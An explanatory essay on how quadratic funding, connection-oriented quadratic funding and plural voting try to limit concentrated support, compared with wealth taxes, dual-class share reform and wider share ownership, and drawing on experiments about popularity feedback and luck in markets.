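Buterin had proposed an earlier remedy in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. Under QF, donors i and j together add 2√(c_i × c_j) to a project's match. Two people who put a very large sum into a fake project and split the proceeds could therefore take almost the whole pool. Buterin multiplies each pair's match by

k_ij = M / (M + T_ij)

where T_ij is √(c_i × c_j) added up over all the projects that both support, and M is an amount that the organisers choose. The more two people's giving overlaps, the smaller the match they create together.

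Suppose M is $50. Two donors who each give $10 to the same project, and fund no other project in common, keep 50/60 of their $20 match, or about $16.70. Two who each give $10,000 keep only $99.50 of a $20,000 match, and no pair can draw more than $100. A group of n people can draw at most n × (n − 1) × M. That is $4,500 for ten people but $495,000 for a hundred, so a group can still gain by recruiting members.

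The discount also leaves a popular project's lead intact. In the earlier example, a project with 100 donors received 80% of the match and a rival with 50 received the rest. If each donor gives $10 to only one project, every pair of donors keeps the same 50/60 of its match, so the split is still 80/20.

A reader of Buterin's proposal worried that it would penalise people who back every climate project because they care about the climate. Buterin conceded that it penalises "genuinely strong preferences" more than ordinary QF does, but thought this was often worth it because close-knit groups need the match less. They can already use other means, such as social pressure or local taxes. Another reader pointed out that two conspirators could each promote a different fake project to strangers and never donate to the same one. Buterin agreed, and doubted that any funding rule could distinguish a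 project that benefits many people from one that has only convinced them it does. The same difficulty arises with a project that people support because it is famous.

### Connection-oriented quadratic funding

Connection-oriented quadratic funding (CO-QF) compares groups instead of individuals. Organisers supply a list of groups and a weight for each membership. Each person's weights add up to 1, so someone in two groups might count half in each. For every project, the algorithm then does the following:

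1. Start with a match of zero.
2. Take two groups, g and h.
3. Add up the gifts from donors who belong to g but not to h, multiplying each gift by the donor's weight in g.
4. Do the same for donors who belong to h but not to g.
5. Multiply the two sums, take the square root and add it to the match.
6. Repeat for every pair of groups, counting each pair in both orders.

Anyone who belongs to both groups is excluded from that comparison. If only one side has donors, the pair adds nothing. As in QF, the sponsor then scales the claims to fit the pool.

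Suppose 20 donors give $10 each. Their claim under QF is $3,800 however organisers group them. Under CO-QF, the claim is zero if they all belong to one group, since there is no second group to compare it with. If they form four separate groups of five, each group gives $50 and is compared with the other three. That makes twelve comparisons, each adding √(50 × 50), or $50, so the claim is $600. If every donor is a group of one, there are 380 comparisons worth $10 each, so the claim is again $3,800.

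With separate groups, CO-QF is equivalent to QF with each group as a single donor. One rich member who gives $50 therefore counts as much as five members who give $10 each. Within a group, influence is proportional to money, which the square root was supposed to prevent.

How well this works depends on whether the groups match people's real ties. The table shows total benefit minus cost when the algorithm is applied to the ten neighbours, first with the sympathy described above and then with none.

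| Grouping | Neighbours who care about each other | Selfish neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of one (ordinary QF) | $1,900 | $10,000 |
| Five groups of two | $9,975 | $7,500 |
| Two groups of five | $6,156 | $3,600 |
| One group (no match) | $3,439 | $1,900 |

Every discount in the table improves on QF if neighbours care about each other, but does harm if they are selfish. Pairing up neighbours who care about each other comes close to the ideal of $10,000. Organisers can see who belongs to which group, but not how much the members care about one another.

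CO-QF reduces concentration when a popular project's donors come from a few groups, but can increase it when they come from many. Suppose a project with 20 donors, split equally among four groups, competes with one that has 40 donors, and everyone gives $10. Under QF, the larger project gets 80% of the match. Under CO-QF, it gets 67%, the same as its share of donations, if its donors come from the same four groups, and 40% if they come from only two. If they come evenly from eight groups, it gets 82%, slightly more than under QF.

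### Discounting votes

Miller and colleagues extend the idea to quadratic voting. In plural voting, as they and others now use the term, organisers first combine the credits of people in the same group. If the groups don't overlap, each adds the square root of its members' combined credits to an option's total.

One reason to discount support from connected people is that voters can gain by trading favours. Suppose votes equal the square root of the credits spent, and two friends with 100 credits each care about different issues. If each friend spends everything on their own issue, each issue gets 10 votes. If each friend spends 50 credits on each issue, each issue gets about 14 votes. Counting the friends as one group removes this gain, because the 100 credits they jointly spend on each issue buy only 10 votes.

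Weyl and Tang give a more general reason, taken from the statistician Lionel Penrose, in *⿻ Voting*, a chapter of their book *Plurality* (the symbol stands for the title). When 10,000 people vote independently, most of their votes cancel out, leaving a typical margin of about 100. A bloc of 100 people who always vote together therefore has about as much weight as the 10,000 combined. But this calculation assumes that the independent voters are evenly divided. If they split 52% to 48%, their margin is 400.

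In *Decentralized Society*, Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin (2022) add that voters with the same affiliations are more likely to share a bias or make the same mistake. Agreement among people with different backgrounds is therefore better evidence that a proposal is good. Unlike the argument about trading favours, this one applies even when nobody has coordinated.

Lexicon's *Plural Voting Model*, the documentation for a voting tool, shows how the discount can change a result. Three colleagues each spend 4 credits on option 1 and 1 credit on option 2. Two unconnected voters each spend 2 credits on option 2.

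| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | 12 | 7 |
| Quadratic voting | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 + √2 + √2 = 5.83 |
| Plural voting | √12 = 3.46 | √3 + √2 + √2 = 4.56 |

Lexicon presents this as a defence against colleagues who had privately agreed how to vote, but the formula would give the same result if they had never discussed the vote. The colleagues are three of the five voters, and they lose because they share an employer. They would win if they could keep their employer out of the records.

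### An older meaning of plural voting

John Stuart Mill used the term quite differently, to mean giving extra votes to the better educated. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he proposed giving nearly every adult a vote and the better educated more than one, with occupation as a rough guide to education. An earlier pamphlet, *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a member of a learned profession. Mill feared that a largely uneducated majority would otherwise control Parliament, and he opposed giving extra votes for property. But education was expensive, so the extra votes would mostly have gone to people who already had an advantage.

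The modern rule also makes votes unequal, but the inequality depends on a voter's ties. In Lexicon's example, each colleague's 4 credits add 1.15 votes to option 1, while 4 credits from an unconnected voter would add 2. One system can still combine the two meanings. Ohlhaver and colleagues propose discounting connected voters, and they also suggest that online organisations could give more voting power to people with reputable work or educational credentials, which is close to Mill's proposal.

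### Trying it at Gitcoin

The first version of CO-QF, which Gitcoin introduced in late 2023, was stricter than the algorithm above. It took an extra square root of a donor's gift if the donor had any tie to the other group in a comparison, so that a coordinated group could never make its match grow in proportion to its giving. Nearly everyone had some tie to everyone else, so the algorithm shrank almost every gift and projects received very similar amounts. Staff, organisers and projects disliked this because they couldn't see how the rule favoured good projects. Miller and colleagues replaced the rule and gave up the mathematical guarantee. Their evidence for this episode is casual conversation, but the episode suggests that people who dislike popularity contests may not want equal shares either.

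The designers also struggled to find out which donors were connected. Only about 20% of donors had public records of the events they attended or the organisations they belonged to. The designers then grouped donors who had supported exactly the same projects, but colluders could evade this by adding small gifts to different projects. Finally, the designers treated each project's donors as a group and weighted each membership by the share of the donor's money that went to that project.

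With this choice, comparisons with project X's own group add nothing to its match, because everyone who gives to X belongs to that group. X gets a match only if some of its donors also support project A and others support project B instead. Suppose 20 people give X $10 each, and ten of them also give $10 to A while the other ten give $10 to B. Everyone counts at half weight, and X's claim is $100. If all 20 had given only to X, its claim would be zero. A new project that brings its own supporters to the site therefore gets no match until they also fund other projects. This could favour projects that existing donors already know.

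After the introduction of CO-QF, organisers of funding rounds could use it, ordinary QF or a hybrid that averaged the two. They used CO-QF or the hybrid in 32 of the 38 rounds that followed (84%), which distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. Miller and colleagues report an adoption rate of 89%, which matches the share of the money.

They also interviewed eight volunteers who had helped run rounds. They avoided Gitcoin employees, who might have praised the company, and donors and projects, who might have favoured whichever rule paid them more. When asked what they liked and disliked, six of the eight said that QF gave too much to the most popular projects, and three of them called this unfair. One said donors had no time to read every description, so support depended on "how many people are able to recall your project's name". Merton had found much the same among scientists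 choosing what to read. The same interviewee thought the advantage was temporary, because a project could attract attention once or twice but would lose support if it didn't deliver.

All eight thought CO-QF distributed money better than QF. Five said it showed more clearly which projects would help the whole community, and three called its results fair. These are the opinions of a few people who ran the rounds, and Gitcoin employed one of the researchers part-time during some of the work. More importantly, the study measured approval, not how the money was distributed. It reports neither a Gini coefficient nor the largest projects' share of funding, so CO-QF could have been popular without making funding less concentrated.

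Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors, in five groups of five, funding a single project with unlimited matching money. The project's benefit grew with the logarithm of its funding, and some groups valued it more than others. The researchers varied how much donors cared about one another and whether they cared about everyone equally or only about their own group. At most, donors cared twice as much about everyone else combined as about themselves. In 50 trials of each setting, CO-QF produced more total welfare than QF or unmatched donations at every level of sympathy tested, even when the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom.

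They conclude that CO-QF does at least as well as QF even in the setting QF was designed for. That can't be true for wholly selfish donors who share a group, as the last column of the neighbours table shows. The simulations didn't include this case. They also had only one project, so they couldn't show whether CO-QF would stop one project from taking money from another.

### The price of the discount

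One interviewee noticed that CO-QF penalises independent judges who agree. Donors who have watched the same projects deliver in round after round may all decide to fund them again. At Gitcoin, their similar donations make them look like a coordinated group, so their support counts for less. The algorithm cannot distinguish donors who share an interest from donors who reached the same conclusion independently, and it will make this mistake more often when it is more obvious which projects are good.

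Supporters can reply that a discount is milder than a ban, and that a very good project should attract some donors who otherwise disagree. But some valuable projects serve only one community, such as a tool that matters a great deal to a small group of programmers and to nobody else. CO-QF would give that tool little matching money even if none of the programmers had coordinated. By the reasoning in Buterin's reply, a close-knit group can pay for its own projects, though this is less convincing when the group is poor.

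Taking part can also become less rewarding. Under QF, donors enjoyed seeing one dollar attract as much as a hundred, and projects had a reason to bring in new people. Half of the interviewees worried that CO-QF weakened both incentives. Two others thought it encouraged donors to look beyond their own favourites, since they had to support several projects for their gifts to count. *COCM* (2024), a presentation for people who run rounds, recommends the algorithm for large, spread-out communities, but not for very close-knit ones or where organisers want projects to advertise a lot. It also warns that people can still exploit the algorithm.

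### Trials of plural voting

Plural voting has much less of a track record than CO-QF. In *Plurality in Practice*, McDowell and Busch acknowledge that rules of this kind have had little experimental testing. They list basic open questions, such as which ties should count, how many to include and whether to weight them equally. They propose field tests in which participants would rate the results for fairness and clarity.

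McDowell, who founded Lexicon, also planned a vote at a workshop in Berlin in May 2024, in which blockchain researchers would divide 100,000 ARB, a cryptocurrency, among research proposals. In *PL*, a series of progress reports, McDowell wrote that the event had attracted more than 70 applicants, but the reports end in April, before the workshop, and contain no results. A volunteer group called Plurality Network has built a similar tool for setting conference agendas. It discounts votes from people who share a workplace or, playfully, a political ideology in the video game Civilization VI. In its description of the tool, the group reports no trial.

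Organisers could find out whether plural voting reduces concentration by counting the ballots from a single vote under both rules and comparing the largest groups' influence under each. Fairness ratings alone wouldn't show whether it does.

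## The case for changing ownership and market structure instead

Discounting the support of connected people changes how a community divides its shared money, but not who was already rich or which companies dominate the markets around it. Some physicists, economists and lawyers look for the causes of concentration in this existing wealth and market power. Their work isn't about quadratic funding, but it suggests the objection that a rule for dividing grants or votes takes effect after fortunes and monopolies have formed, and handles too little money to undo them.

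### Fair bets that end with one owner

Wealth can concentrate even if nobody has an advantage in any single trade. The physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed a simple model of this in 2002, and the writer Brian Hayes named it the yard-sale model. People trade things of roughly equal value, but one of them often pays slightly too much, so some wealth changes hands. The model treats these mistakes as coin tosses:

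1. Choose two people at random.
2. Set the stake at a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth.
3. Toss a fair coin. The loser pays the stake to the winner.
4. Repeat with a new pair.

Suppose two people have $100 each and the stake is always 20% of the poorer person's wealth. The first stake is $20, so one ends up with $120 and the other with $80. The next stake is 20% of $80, or $16. If the poorer person wins it, they have $96 and the other has $104, even though each has won once.

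If someone is the poorer party in every bet, each win multiplies their wealth by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. One win and one loss leave them with 96% of what they had, and fifty of each leave them with 13%. Every bet is still fair, since they are equally likely to gain or lose the same sum. A few poor people have long winning streaks, which keeps the average up while most of the others get poorer.

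*The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) attributes this to the size of the stakes. The $16 stake is a fifth of the poorer person's wealth but only 13% of the richer person's, so the richer person can afford to lose more often. One person almost surely ends up with everything, however many take part. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (2023) calls this result the yard-sale theorem.

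Tilting the odds slightly towards the poorer party doesn't stop wealth from concentrating, according to *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012). With stakes of 20%, the poorer party would have to win more than 55% of the time to prevent it. Smaller stakes only slow the process down. A poor person who wins and loses equally often loses half their wealth in about 34 trades at 20% stakes, and in about 14,000 trades at 1% stakes.

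Shares in Pólya's urn stabilize as the total grows. The yard-sale model has a fixed total and stakes that stay proportional to wealth, so shares keep changing until one person has nearly everything.

### When redistribution is enough

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, add a wealth tax to the model. In each period, everyone pays a fraction τ of their wealth, and the government returns the money in equal shares. Someone with wealth w therefore gains

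τ × (average wealth − w)

which is negative for anyone richer than average. If the coin is fair, even a small tax of this kind keeps any one person from holding a lasting fraction of a large economy's wealth.

They then bias the coin towards the richer party, as better advice or cheaper credit might do in real life. The bias grows with the gap in wealth, and ζ measures its strength. An oligarchy, in which one person holds a fixed fraction of all wealth however large the population, appears when

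ζ > τ

and the oligarch's share is then 1 − τ/ζ.

An oligarch emerges when the advantage of being rich (ζ) is stronger than redistribution (τ). If ζ is 3% a year and τ is 2%, a very rich person gains about 3% a year from trading while other people still hold nearly all the wealth, and pays 2% in tax, so their fortune grows. As it grows, the others have less wealth left to lose, and the rich person's trading gains shrink. Once the rich person owns a third of all wealth, those gains have fallen to two thirds of 3%, or 2%, and the tax cancels them. With the same tax, they would end up with half of all wealth at an advantage of 4%, and three quarters at 8%. Boghosian and colleagues also simulated economies of 64 to 512 people, and the richest person's share came close to this formula, especially in the larger economies.

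How sudden the change is depends on how the advantage works. In an earlier model by Cristian Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer party had the same edge however small the wealth gap, and crossing the threshold sent all the wealth to one person.

Preventing an oligarchy is also much easier than making wealth equal. When bets are fair, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to 0.25 takes about 6.4 times as much redistribution per trade, and lowering it to 0.10 takes another 6.4 times as much. The redistribution must also continue, because dividing all wealth equally once would only restart the process.

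The model leaves out production and consumption, which Boghosian and colleagues want to add before anyone uses it for policy. They also find it hard to match τ to real data. Because everyone in the model is equally able, it proves that large fortunes can arise without merit, but not that actual fortunes did. Fagereng and colleagues found in Norway that lasting differences between investors also matter.

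Redistribution doesn't have to be in cash. *Econophysics Through Computation* (2020) reports a very good fit to real data when the model's government spends its taxes on roads and other public goods for everyone. A funding rule could help decide which public goods to buy, but if people benefit in proportion to their wealth, the spending returns to the rich exactly what the tax took from them. Quadratic funding could come close to this, since in the earlier example it sent nine times as much public money to the richer street.

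### Founders who keep control

Real investors choose whom to back and on what terms, unlike people in the yard-sale model, who trade with whomever they happen to meet. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, many of which fail. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder Friendly* explains that the most successful funds depend on one or two enormous winners. These funds therefore want founders to take big risks, and in return offer them more control, more job security and a soft landing if the company fails.

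David Kampmann (2025), in *The political economy of venture capital*, argues that venture capital is itself a winner-take-most market. After the dot-com crash, a small group of new funds competed with established ones by letting founders keep voting control. The success of these funds, and of early founder-controlled companies whose investors cashed out between 2010 and 2014, encouraged other investors to accept the same terms. Capital became more concentrated among the leading funds, while a few founders kept control of companies that came to dominate their markets.

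Aggarwal and colleagues also find that founders get more control when they have more bargaining power. They attribute the rise in founder control to plentiful private capital and to new technology that lets companies operate with less outside money.

Founders usually keep control through dual-class shares, which give insiders more votes per share than the public. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, it sold shares with one vote each, while Elon Musk and a few other insiders held shares with ten. Adams and Ferreira (2026) report in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that Musk has a claim to about 42% of the company's cash flows but more than 80% of the votes. Quadratic voting has the opposite effect, because votes grow more slowly than the money behind them. Adams and Ferreira calculate that companies with unequal voting rights made up about 10% of new US listings in 2000 and 35% in 2025.

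It is less clear that these shares keep bad managers in office. Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, which covers companies with venture funding, found that they stayed a median of 5.6 years after listing, against 4.4 at single-class firms. The difference arose because other companies bought single-class firms more often, and dual-class executives still tended to lose their jobs when they performed badly.

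Avoiding a takeover is one way to keep control, but Adams and Ferreira describe theories in which dual-class shares make a change of control easier, because a buyer needs fewer shares to get a majority of the votes. Founders can also keep control after they stop running a company. Alphabet's founders gave up their executive roles in 2019, but DSA Observatory's *Shareholder Control and the New Politics of Platform Regulation* (2026) notes that they still share control of the company.

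Kampmann's study thus helps explain why a few people make the decisions at large technology companies. But giving shareholders equal votes wouldn't necessarily reduce those companies' market share, because ordinary shareholders also profit from a dominant position.

### Who owns the shares

In *Unequal Ownership* (2025), the law professors Eldar and Van Loo focus more on who gets the profits. The bottom 90% of American households held about 22% of the stock in public companies in 2000 and about 11% two decades later, although more households than ever own some. Meanwhile, companies gained more power over prices. Eldar and Van Loo cite an estimate that the typical business charged 21% more than its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) in 1980 and 61% more in 2016.

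One proposal is to spread stock ownership more widely instead of relying only on stronger competition. Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of income account for about 66% of consumer spending but own about 11% of corporate stock. Suppose companies use their market power to take an extra $100 million from consumers, who pay in proportion to their spending. These households lose about $66 million and get back about $11 million as owners. If they owned 30% of the stock, they would get back $30 million.

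Wider ownership might also lower prices, because a company's customers would rather pay less than earn slightly more profit on their shares. In Eldar and Van Loo's example of a market with two companies, prices fall to the competitive level once customers own half of each. But this requires managers to consider their shareholders' interests as customers, which Eldar and Van Loo admit they might not do. Institutions such as pension and index funds hold about 72% of US public stock, and they mainly want profits. The gain from sharing profits is more certain because it doesn't depend on managers changing their behaviour.

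Eldar and Van Loo suggest several ways to widen ownership, including tax breaks for small investors, investing part of Social Security in stocks, and demanding shares for the public when the government rescues companies. If people could sell their new shares, many who needed cash would probably sell them to richer people. A permanent fund that paid everyone a yearly dividend would be closer to the continuing redistribution in Boghosian and colleagues' model.

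### The size of the grants

Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding* (2026) puts its grants programme's total payments at over $60 million, spread over more than 3,700 projects, or roughly $16,000 each. The programme has run since 2019 and is the largest user of quadratic funding, but the sums around it are far larger:

| | Amount | Compared with Gitcoin's total |
|---|---|---|
| Gitcoin's payments since 2019 | over $60 million | |
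| Funding needed for Ethereum's core developers, June 2026 | $30 million | half |
| Highest market value of projects Gitcoin has funded | $28.2 billion | 470 times |
| Money SpaceX raised by going public | over $85 billion | 1,400 times |
| Value of SpaceX when it went public | $1.77 trillion | 29,500 times |

The comparison with the two market values exaggerates the gap, because market value isn't money that anyone could hand out. It is fairer to compare the funding with the needs of the core developers, who maintain software that all Ethereum projects depend on, the kind of public good that quadratic funding is for. Mathew (2026) reports in *ETH Needs $30M For Core Developers* that they were $20 million short. In late 2025, two quadratic rounds in Gitcoin's programme had $300,000 in matching money for 78 projects, an average of less than $4,000 each, and donors gave another $36,657. The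 matching money would have covered 1.5% of the developers' shortfall.

The programme's future is also uncertain. Gitcoin DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs Gitcoin, requested about $1.05 million from its treasury for its operations in 2026. Its Grants Lab had already dissolved in mid-2025. In a budget report for early 2026, the DAO's chief of staff, MathildaDV, wrote that the DAO was preparing for "a significant strategic pivot".

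In the earlier example of a market with a feedback exponent of 2, a corrective rule had to distribute about 65% of all new units to stop the leader from pulling further ahead. Gitcoin distributes a far smaller share in the markets around it. It could still make a difference among free-software projects with little other income, where grants are a large part of what they compete for.

### What each remedy changes

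The alternatives to funding rules act on different parts of the compounding process:

| Remedy | Effect on compounding | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive taxes | Take more from the leaders each year and can pay for transfers to others | Must continue indefinitely |
| Blocking mergers | Keeps leaders from buying their rivals | Doesn't stop a company that grows by itself |
| Breaking up companies | Makes market shares more equal but leaves the exponent unchanged | The lead can grow back |
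| Interoperability | Can lower the exponent by letting rivals' products work with the leader's | Needs constant supervision |
| Wider ownership | Gives more people a share of the leaders' profits | The market itself may stay concentrated |

A progressive income tax is the most familiar of these, but the tax in Boghosian and colleagues' model falls on wealth. An income tax slows the growth of a fortune without reducing what its owner already has. Eldar and Van Loo add that redistribution could widen share ownership, because middle-income households would probably invest some of the money.

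They also quote the legal scholar Robert Bork, who objected to break-ups on the grounds that if a court split a monopoly into five equal parts, the forces that created it would create another. This is true when the exponent is above 1. A break-up may also raise costs if one large company could produce more cheaply than several small ones.

Interoperability deals with those forces directly. It matters most where products become more valuable as more people use them, because a small service is far more useful if its customers can reach everyone on the large one. If interoperability brings the exponent below 1, the lead shrinks without any transfer of money.

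The leader controls the technical details and has an incentive to create subtle obstacles. Companies have got around simpler rules than this. Eldar and Van Loo note that when local governments limited the price of basic cable television, cable companies added hidden fees and equipment charges.

### What funding rules can still do

Supporters of quadratic funding can reply that a small grant has a large effect if it comes early. Suppose the exponent is 2 and a new project has 1 unit against the leader's 2. Its chance of getting the next unit is 20%, and a grant of one unit raises this to 50%. If the project has 100 units against the leader's 200, its chance is again 20%, but the same grant raises it only to 20.3%. Comparing Gitcoin's total with the size of a mature market therefore understates what its grants could do in a new one.

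In the foreword to Gitcoin's impact report, Scott Moore writes that Gitcoin's grants helped Optimism, Prysm, Uniswap and WalletConnect become sustainable. Optimism and Uniswap later put money into matching pools. But Gitcoin chose these examples from thousands of projects, and they might have succeeded without its help. An early grant can also change who wins without making the market less concentrated, since a successful challenger may become the next dominant company.

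Shared infrastructure avoids this problem if anyone can use it. WalletConnect, for example, makes software that connects cryptocurrency wallets to applications, so a new wallet doesn't have to persuade each application to support it. This form of interoperability didn't need a regulator. Companies tend to neglect such software because paying for it also helps their competitors. But if the owner of a dominant service refuses to use it, a legal requirement would still be necessary to open up that service.

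Funding rules are also much easier to introduce. Gitcoin has held more than 230 rounds without the legislative approval that a wealth tax or a national share-buying programme would need. Eldar and Van Loo concede that the political will for large share purchases may not exist in normal times. But a voluntary round can distribute only what its sponsors choose to give, so it can't raise money from unwilling people as a tax can.

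## How much of a lead is earned and how much comes from being ahead

Whether a community should offset a lead depends partly on how the leader got it. Moving money towards rivals corrects a mistake if the leading project got ahead through luck and early fame, but it funds worse work if that project is simply better.

### The case for leaving leaders alone

Suppose 1,000 people can each listen to one of two songs. Copies cost nothing, and everyone would get $10 worth of enjoyment from song A and $8 from song B. If they all choose A, their enjoyment is worth $10,000. If half switch to B to spread listening more equally, the total falls to $9,000 because those 500 people are each $2 worse off. Popularity also saves newcomers the trouble of searching, since they can start with whatever earlier listeners liked.

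A similar argument applies to research. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that researchers differ in quality and that rewarding the best can be good for science, but warns that the Matthew effect may go further than this justifies. According to *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, life scientists in Japan who received larger grants already had better records, and went on to publish more and contribute more to new topics.

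But the Japanese comparison doesn't account for how much each yen achieved, and a grant, unlike a recording, can't go to everyone at once. Suppose a funder has 100 units to divide between two researchers. With x units, the better one produces 2√x useful results and the other produces √x. Giving everything to the better researcher yields 20 results, an equal split yields 21.2, and giving the better researcher 80 units and the other 20 yields 22.4, the most possible. The better researcher should get more, but even an equal split produces more than giving that researcher everything.

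Evidence from Canada suggests that research funding has diminishing returns. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared university researchers' grants with their articles and citations over four years. Researchers with larger grants had only slightly more impact, and their impact per dollar was lower. They may do more expensive kinds of research, so this doesn't prove that splitting the grants would have produced more.

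The efficiency argument therefore supports some concentration, in proportion to how much better the leaders are. How much better they are is hard to measure because nobody can rerun history to see whether the same people would win again, but several experiments have approximated a rerun.

### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, later known as the Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them from one to five stars and could then download them.

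The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of bands and songs. They divided the others among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the worlds were eight separate runs of the same market.

The experiment measured a song's quality by its downloads in the independent group. Those downloads reflect what this audience liked when nobody influenced it, and a critic might have ranked the songs differently.

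The experiment had two versions. In one, songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the other, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. In both versions, Gini coefficients for downloads were higher in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and they were higher with the sorted column than with the grid. Popular songs had no better position in the grid, so the download counts were enough to increase inequality there. In the column, some of the extra inequality may have come from people starting at the top of the page.

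The counts also made success harder to predict. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Since the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, much of this variation was luck. Superstar theory, which derives large gaps in income from small gaps in talent, can't explain this variation.

Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well. Almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people see advertising and reviews and can talk to one another.

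The Music Lab kept the songs fixed, but in a real market popularity also affects what people make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), 1,008 participants looked at a collection of images and added their own drawings. When they could see how often others had copied each image, the collection became less varied and changed more slowly. The images were also less attractive and creative at first, though this may have reversed later, perhaps because visible popularity protected good innovations. The efficiency argument covers only works that already exist, so it leaves out works people don't make because they are copying the leader.

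### Random early help

Another way to separate luck from merit is to give some people a head start at random. In 2014, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors published experiments of this kind on four real websites. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a press release from University College London, gives these results:

| Website | Help given at random | Measure of later success | Without help | With help |
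|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation | Received a further donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | Rated "very helpful" by others | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia (encyclopedia) | An award for editors | Received a further award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | Received a further signature | 52% | 66% |

The help had nothing to do with merit, so the differences must come from the help itself or from chance. The petition result is the weakest, since van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later described the original effect on signing as not significant. They repeated the test with 400 petitions in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* and found that more initial signatures brought more new ones, but the effect was small.

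Larger gifts achieved little more than small ones. In his summary of the 2014 paper, the sociologist Kieran Healy describes a second Kickstarter experiment, in which the researchers gave some projects nothing, some 1% of their goal from one donor, and some 4% from four donors. Later donors supported 32% of the projects that received nothing, 74% of those with one donation and 87% of those with four. The first donation more than doubled a project's likelihood of attracting another, but the difference between one donation and four could have been due to chance.

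This gives a rough estimate of the feedback exponent. Projects that started with four donations later received 1.91 times as many as projects that started with one. Since four to the power 0.47 is about 1.91, the exponent was around a half, well below the level at which one participant takes everything. On Epinions, reviews that started with four good ratings did slightly worse afterwards than reviews that started with one, so the exponent there was near zero. The formula doesn't work for projects with no donations, which seem to struggle because nobody wants to donate first.

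Reputation works similarly in trade. *Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2016) describes a laboratory market in which participants could see how others had behaved in past exchanges. They preferred partners with a good record to those with none, so equally trustworthy participants ended up with very unequal amounts of trade.

These results support the argument for small early grants, since a single donation can get a project noticed. They also suggest that the benefit may not last, since the early donations made no difference to how many Kickstarter projects reached their funding goal. Anyone can buy a first donation or a first good review, so a system that rewards early support also rewards people who fake it.

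### Do better options catch up?

An inferior product can stay ahead only if its popularity attracts enough new buyers to maintain its share. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) argues that this happens less often than people think. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A over B on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers took A. If later people compromise between their own taste and what others chose, perhaps 55% of them choose A. That is still a majority, but it lowers A's overall share, so the next people feel less pressure to choose A, and eventually B takes the lead.

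Van de Rijt asked 5,068 people to choose between two options in seven cases, including wallpaper, music and election candidates. Without information about other people's choices, 31 to 41% chose the less popular option. Van de Rijt then showed another group false counts that gave this option a lead of about 93% to 7%. The first hundred people in that group split roughly evenly between the two options, and by the end the option preferred without the counts had overtaken the other in all seven cases.

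Song rankings in the Music Lab also generally moved closer to quality over time. van de Rijt measured the correlation between each world's ranking of the songs and their ranking by quality, where 1 means identical order. With the random grid, the average correlation across the eight worlds rose from 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.78 in the second. Listeners choosing independently would have produced about 0.79, so the correction was almost complete. With the sorted column, the average rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark of 0.75, and in one world the correlation fell. Listing popular songs first seems to have slowed the correction.

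*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later Music Lab experiment with 12,207 participants in all. Partway through, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking in two worlds, so that later participants there saw the least popular song at the top with the largest download count. For most songs, this false popularity became partly real. But van de Rijt examined the 20 pairs in which a worse song had swapped places with a better one, and found that the worse song's advantage had shrunk in every pair. Among the second half of the participants, the original favourite beat the original last-place song by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

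A market can rank songs in the right order and still exaggerate the gap between them. If people would split 60/40 between two songs on their own but 80/20 when they can see the counts, the better song wins either way, but its lead grows from 20 points to 60. Two thirds of the larger lead then comes from people seeing the counts. Van de Rijt accepts that social influence exaggerates differences in quality like this, and this exaggeration shows up in a Gini coefficient.

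Some leads don't correct themselves. In another version of the seven choices, participants saw only the options that two earlier participants had picked. If both had picked A, the new participant got A automatically. The less popular option then kept its lead in two of the seven cases. Many participants never had the chance to choose B, and people hadn't become more eager to follow the crowd. A donation website that shows most visitors only its leading projects could have the same effect.

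Being labelled the leader can also be enough to keep an option ahead. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) measured how much an option gains from moving just ahead of its rival. Suppose 45% of people choose A when the two options are equally popular, so B has an advantage of 10 percentage points. If taking a tiny lead adds 10 points to A's share of new choices, 55% choose A and the lead can last. If it adds only 3 points, 48% choose A and the lead disappears. In their notation, M is the jump in A's share from just behind to just ahead, which is 20 points in the first case (35% to 55%) and 6 in the second (42% to 48%), and d is the difference in appeal. The worse option can lock in its lead whenever M is greater than d.

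They checked this against three earlier experiments. The worse option finished ahead in at least one trial for 27 of the 28 questions where M was larger than d, but for only 5 of the 29 where it was not larger. Lock-in was most common in an experiment that told participants which side was ahead but not by how much. Exact counts let people see a lead shrinking, while a label such as "most popular" stays the same until the lead is gone. Such a lead can also settle at 55 or 60% without growing into a monopoly.

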